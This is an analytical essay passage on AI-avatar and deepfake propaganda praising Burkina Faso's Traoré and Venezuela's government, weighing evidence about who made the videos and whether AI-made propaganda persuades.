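There is no known survey of Burkinabe viewers about the videos. Even with a good survey, it would have been hard to separate the effect of two short clips from the effect of the government's break with France the same month.

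### Two early assessments

Tracy Harwood, the professor who suspected "keyboard warriors", told Vice she would be surprised if anyone really fell for the videos. She asked who would trust online content that supported a political position after the revelations about Russian interference in politics, and said people affected by political issues needed "ground truth, not virtual truth". The avatars' stiff faces and mispronunciations support her doubts. But her argument was about what people ought to want from political content. She had no evidence of how viewers in Burkina Faso had reacted, and Maiga's account, if honest, is a small counterexample to her view.

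Graphika focused more on production in its February 2023 report on Wolf News. It identified fast, cheap content as the main benefit of the avatars, and expected commercial tools to help influence operations make better fakes in larger numbers. It was unimpressed by the results so far, and concluded that AI was "not a magic cure-all". The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and none of the Wolf News videos it found had received more than 300 views.

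Graphika also warned that others had quickly adopted the same tactics, most recently in Burkina Faso. The Burkina Faso videos are unlikely to have been an imitation of Wolf News, because hardly anyone had seen it and Graphika had not yet published its findings. Their maker probably found the software the same way thousands of ordinary customers did. If so, Graphika's point about cost is even stronger, because propagandists don't need to learn from each other when a company advertises the tool to everyone.

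Harwood and Graphika could both have been right, since she was talking about whether people believe such videos and Graphika mainly about their supply. It is harder to say whether many unconvincing videos eventually have an effect.

### The Venezuelan newscasts

In February 2023 a YouTube channel called House of News Español used Synthesia's stock avatars as newsreaders. One, "Noah", disputed that Venezuela's economy was "really destroyed", and another listed the supposed earnings of a baseball tournament. According to Vice, Noah's video had 270,000 views, at least 900 times as many as any of the Wolf News videos, although both were made with the same inexpensive software.

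Distribution explains much of the difference. Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023) reported that the newscasts ran as advertisements on YouTube, and El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023) reported paid placement on TikTok. The campaign therefore bought some of its views and cost more than a subscription. Minor pro-government personalities then shared the videos as favourable coverage from abroad.

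The videos also aired on state television, and the YouTube figures don't count those viewers. Adrián González, who runs the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News, told Vice that hosts played the videos directly from tweets, which let them avoid responsibility for the content. A presenter on the state channel VTV said people were discussing the baseball figures "in the United States and a large part of Latin America", according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). Viewers had fewer ways to check such claims because internet providers had blocked independent news sites the year before, as The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) noted.

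González also disputed the argument that such videos were too clumsy to work. Foreigners might notice the broken English, he said, but "Venezuelans don't notice that really", and the videos had Spanish subtitles. Similarly, a French speaker in Burkina Faso might have missed the stilted English of the Alisha video, but is unlikely to have missed the mispronunciation of the country's name.

No one has yet measured how the newscasts affected Venezuelan opinion. The head of ProBox, a group that tracks disinformation, told The Irish Times that the content could be very persuasive. Nisos, a security company, concluded in *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) that the effort "did not generate significant influence". It traced the channel to a likely operator with business connections to the government's propaganda network,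 but found no direct link to the government itself. President Nicolás Maduro had mocked the suggestion that his government was responsible. Whoever ordered the videos, state television found them useful enough to broadcast.

### The later praise for Traoré

AI-made propaganda for Traoré was reaching larger audiences by 2024. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin*, published that August, examined twelve accounts that praised Russia and the Sahel's military leaders in French. At least eight appeared to use AI narration, often over footage stolen from news outlets. One of the most popular videos, which claimed the French president was frustrated by another French politician's contacts with Russia, had 150,000 plays. A clip of Traoré greeting Russia's foreign minister had more than 80,000, but the footage was apparently real, so AI may have had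 little to do with its appeal. DFRLab chose accounts with thousands of followers as a case study, so its figures don't describe TikTok propaganda in general.

A much bigger wave began in late April 2025. According to the BBC's *Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (2025), hundreds of AI-generated videos presented Traoré as a pan-African hero. Online support for him had surged that month after the head of US Africa Command accused him before the US Senate of using the country's gold to protect his regime. Nothing connects this wave to the videos of January 2023. Its makers mostly imitated famous people instead of using stock avatars, and posted openly on platforms that could pay them for views.

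Many of the videos were songs. One used the likeness of the American singer R. Kelly and had 1.8 million views when the BBC spoke to its creator. Others were speeches that Traoré never gave. *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined one that lasted more than 25 minutes. One version on Facebook had 626,000 likes. Specialists found that his right ear appeared twice at one point, and the speaker gave his age as 34 when Traoré was 37. Full Fact also matched the creases in his uniform to a photograph from 2023.

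For a wider count, New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* identified 45 TikTok accounts promoting Traoré or one of the two rival generals in Sudan's war. It found that their 25 most popular videos had 95 million views in total and their top 100 had 144 million, so a quarter of those videos received about two-thirds of the views. The magazine did not give a separate figure for Traoré.

These numbers are far higher than any recorded for the 2023 videos, but they are poor evidence of persuasion. A view may last only a few seconds, and a like doesn't show whether someone thought the speech was real or already admired Traoré. The totals also don't show how many viewers were Burkinabe. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* notes that the largest numbers of posts building up his image often come from outside the country.

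The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found opposition accounts in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea using a fake Traoré speech to criticise their own governments. One Papua New Guinean account's video praising Traoré as a model for new leadership had more than 8,000 shares. The original speech's creator may never have had those countries in mind.

### Who makes the videos

The firmest attribution is for the R. Kelly video, whose creator identified himself. The 33-year-old Nigerian told the BBC that he was a fan of Traoré and had earned $2,000 from the video on YouTube. That is about $1.10 per thousand views and would pay for more than five years of Synthesia's cheapest plan at 2023 prices. His case shows that a creator can have both political and financial motives. New Lines Magazine found accounts selling courses on how to profit from viral AI videos.

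Advertising revenue is also the likely motive behind the three YouTube channels that HumAngle linked to Europe. Two of them listed France as their location, and their videos carried advertisements. The conclusion that one team in France ran all three is much less secure, because a channel's owner can hide its real location and HumAngle relied on AI models for much of the language analysis that suggested a common author.

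Evidence of state involvement comes mostly from people who know the region, not from traces in particular videos. The anonymous Burkinabe specialist who accused Maiga of leading the junta's online propaganda unit called it the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions, or BIR-C. The specialist said in *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, that some people spreading the material worked for the unit and others wanted money. An article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, attributes the celebrity deepfakes to the regime's "propaganda forces" but does not trace any deepfake to an official.

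The same specialist ruled out direct Russian links to the unit, though Russia amplified its message. An American researcher, also anonymous, told AFP that some reports had established Russian connections, particularly in campaigns aimed at Ghana and Nigeria. Philip Obaji, a Nigerian journalist, said agents linked to Russia had paid media in Burkina Faso and Togo to relay such campaigns. Paying for distribution is different from making the videos, and each claim could be true of some campaigns but not others.

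It is easier to show that accounts are coordinated than to show who sponsors them. Code for Africa, a non-profit that investigates disinformation, found 165 Facebook accounts using identical wording to promote a false claim that Putin had sent special forces to protect Traoré. The claim got more than 10.9 million views in ten days, but it did not involve an AI video. The identical wording also doesn't identify a sponsor. PRNigeria's *The Propaganda Machines Selling Burkina Faso as Africa's Economic Miracle*, a 2026 investigation that Code for Africa supported, mapped a network of channels publishing near-identical scripts. One channel had 71.5 million views across 133 videos. The investigation did not establish a direct link between the channels and Russian operations.

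### Sharing a fake knowingly

Harwood doubted that anyone would be fooled. The later videos suggest that whether people are fooled is too narrow a test, because some share the videos while knowing or suspecting that they are fake. One viewer of a fake speech commented, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." John Mutuma, a Kenyan law student, told New Lines Magazine that the clips "speak to a truth I feel inside" even if they aren't real.

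HumAngle found that many of the more than 300 comments beneath another speech on LinkedIn came from people who treated it as real, while a sizeable share came from people who recognised it as fake and welcomed it anyway. When one user objected that it was a deepfake, another replied, "So what?" A later fake, circulated after Uganda's 2026 election, also drew both praise for Traoré and complaints about AI, according to Dubawa's *Traore's video addressing African youth after Uganda election, AI-generated*.

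Deception still matters. The earliest copy of the speech that Full Fact examined was labelled "entirely fictional content" in its YouTube description, but the same description billed it as a speech the mainstream media didn't want people to hear. Someone who saw only a copy on Facebook might never have read the disclaimer. Commenters are not a representative sample of viewers, so nobody can say what proportion were deceived.

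Propagandists elsewhere have also found they don't need to hide their use of AI. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and, in India, political consultants and influencers. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, and wanted to persuade viewers rather than deceive them. The interviews are good evidence of how creators work, but not of whether voters changed their minds.

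Experiments suggest that people can be influenced by material they know is synthetic. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that disclosure alone did not weaken a message. Warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reported two experiments with 3,208 participants, in which short warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI by about 48%. The results are compatible because a warning can put people on their guard against a message's influence, while a label states where the message came from. They suggest that viewers who spotted the avatars in the Burkina Faso videos could still have been influenced by the message.

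### Whether AI makes propaganda more effective

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, November 2025) reviewed nine influence campaigns that used AI, eight of them aligned with Russia or China. It found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the content was still poor and attracted little engagement from real users. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had published more than 4,500 videos and collected 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video. Yet some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

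The report is strong evidence that using AI doesn't guarantee an audience, but weaker evidence about AI propaganda as a whole, because investigators can only review the campaigns they catch, and sloppy ones are easier to catch. The report also doesn't compare similar campaigns with and without AI.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a comparison by studying DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. In September 2023 the site switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI. It then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its more active period before the switch. The researchers showed American adults articles about Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after, and analysed 880 responses. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but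 the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

AI seems to have increased this site's output without making each article more convincing. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI might not account for the whole increase. The survey also measured the effect on people who were given an article to read, and most propagandists struggle to get people to read their articles.

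Cheap material can be useful even if few people read it. DC Weekly's routine articles probably made the site look like a working newspaper, so that a few carefully invented stories would seem credible. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, about the Ukrainian president buying yachts.

Repetition is another possible advantage. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* links this effect to AI's ability to reword one message many times. Low costs also make experimenting easier. PRNigeria found that within three days of a video about a supposed cotton deal between Burkina Faso and Bangladesh, three other channels had posted near-identical versions, each with a different value for the deal. PRNigeria interpreted this as testing which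 version attracted the most engagement, though the channels could have been copying each other carelessly.

Earlier experiments showed that AI-written propaganda can change stated opinions. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested articles written by GPT-3, an early language model. According to the summary in *When Agents Persuade* (2026), 43.5% of participants who read them agreed with the central claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group. Changing opinions does not necessarily change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but from conversations with AI, which, unlike a recorded avatar, can respond to a person's objections.

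Research on fakes already in circulation has more mixed results. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 items that Full Fact had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm and 66 had little or none, 24 of them because too few people believed them. The researchers estimated potential harm rather than measuring actual effects, and Full Fact had not confirmed that AI was involved in every case. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that every popular fake succeeds.

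Claims about the Traoré videos' effects in West Africa rely mainly on anecdotes and expert opinion. Samira Sawlani, a journalist, told New Lines Magazine that acquaintances in Kenya repeated lines about Traoré that they had seen on WhatsApp or Instagram. Silas Jonathan, a Nigerian investigator, told PRNigeria that online propaganda about the Sahel's juntas had shaped attitudes offline, citing protesters who waved Russian flags in Nigeria in 2024. Those protests preceded the 2025 wave of Traoré videos, so they can't be evidence of its effect, though earlier propaganda may have contributed to them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, notes that little research exists on public reactions to deepfakes in fragile states. None of the experiments described here tested avatar videos on people in Burkina Faso.
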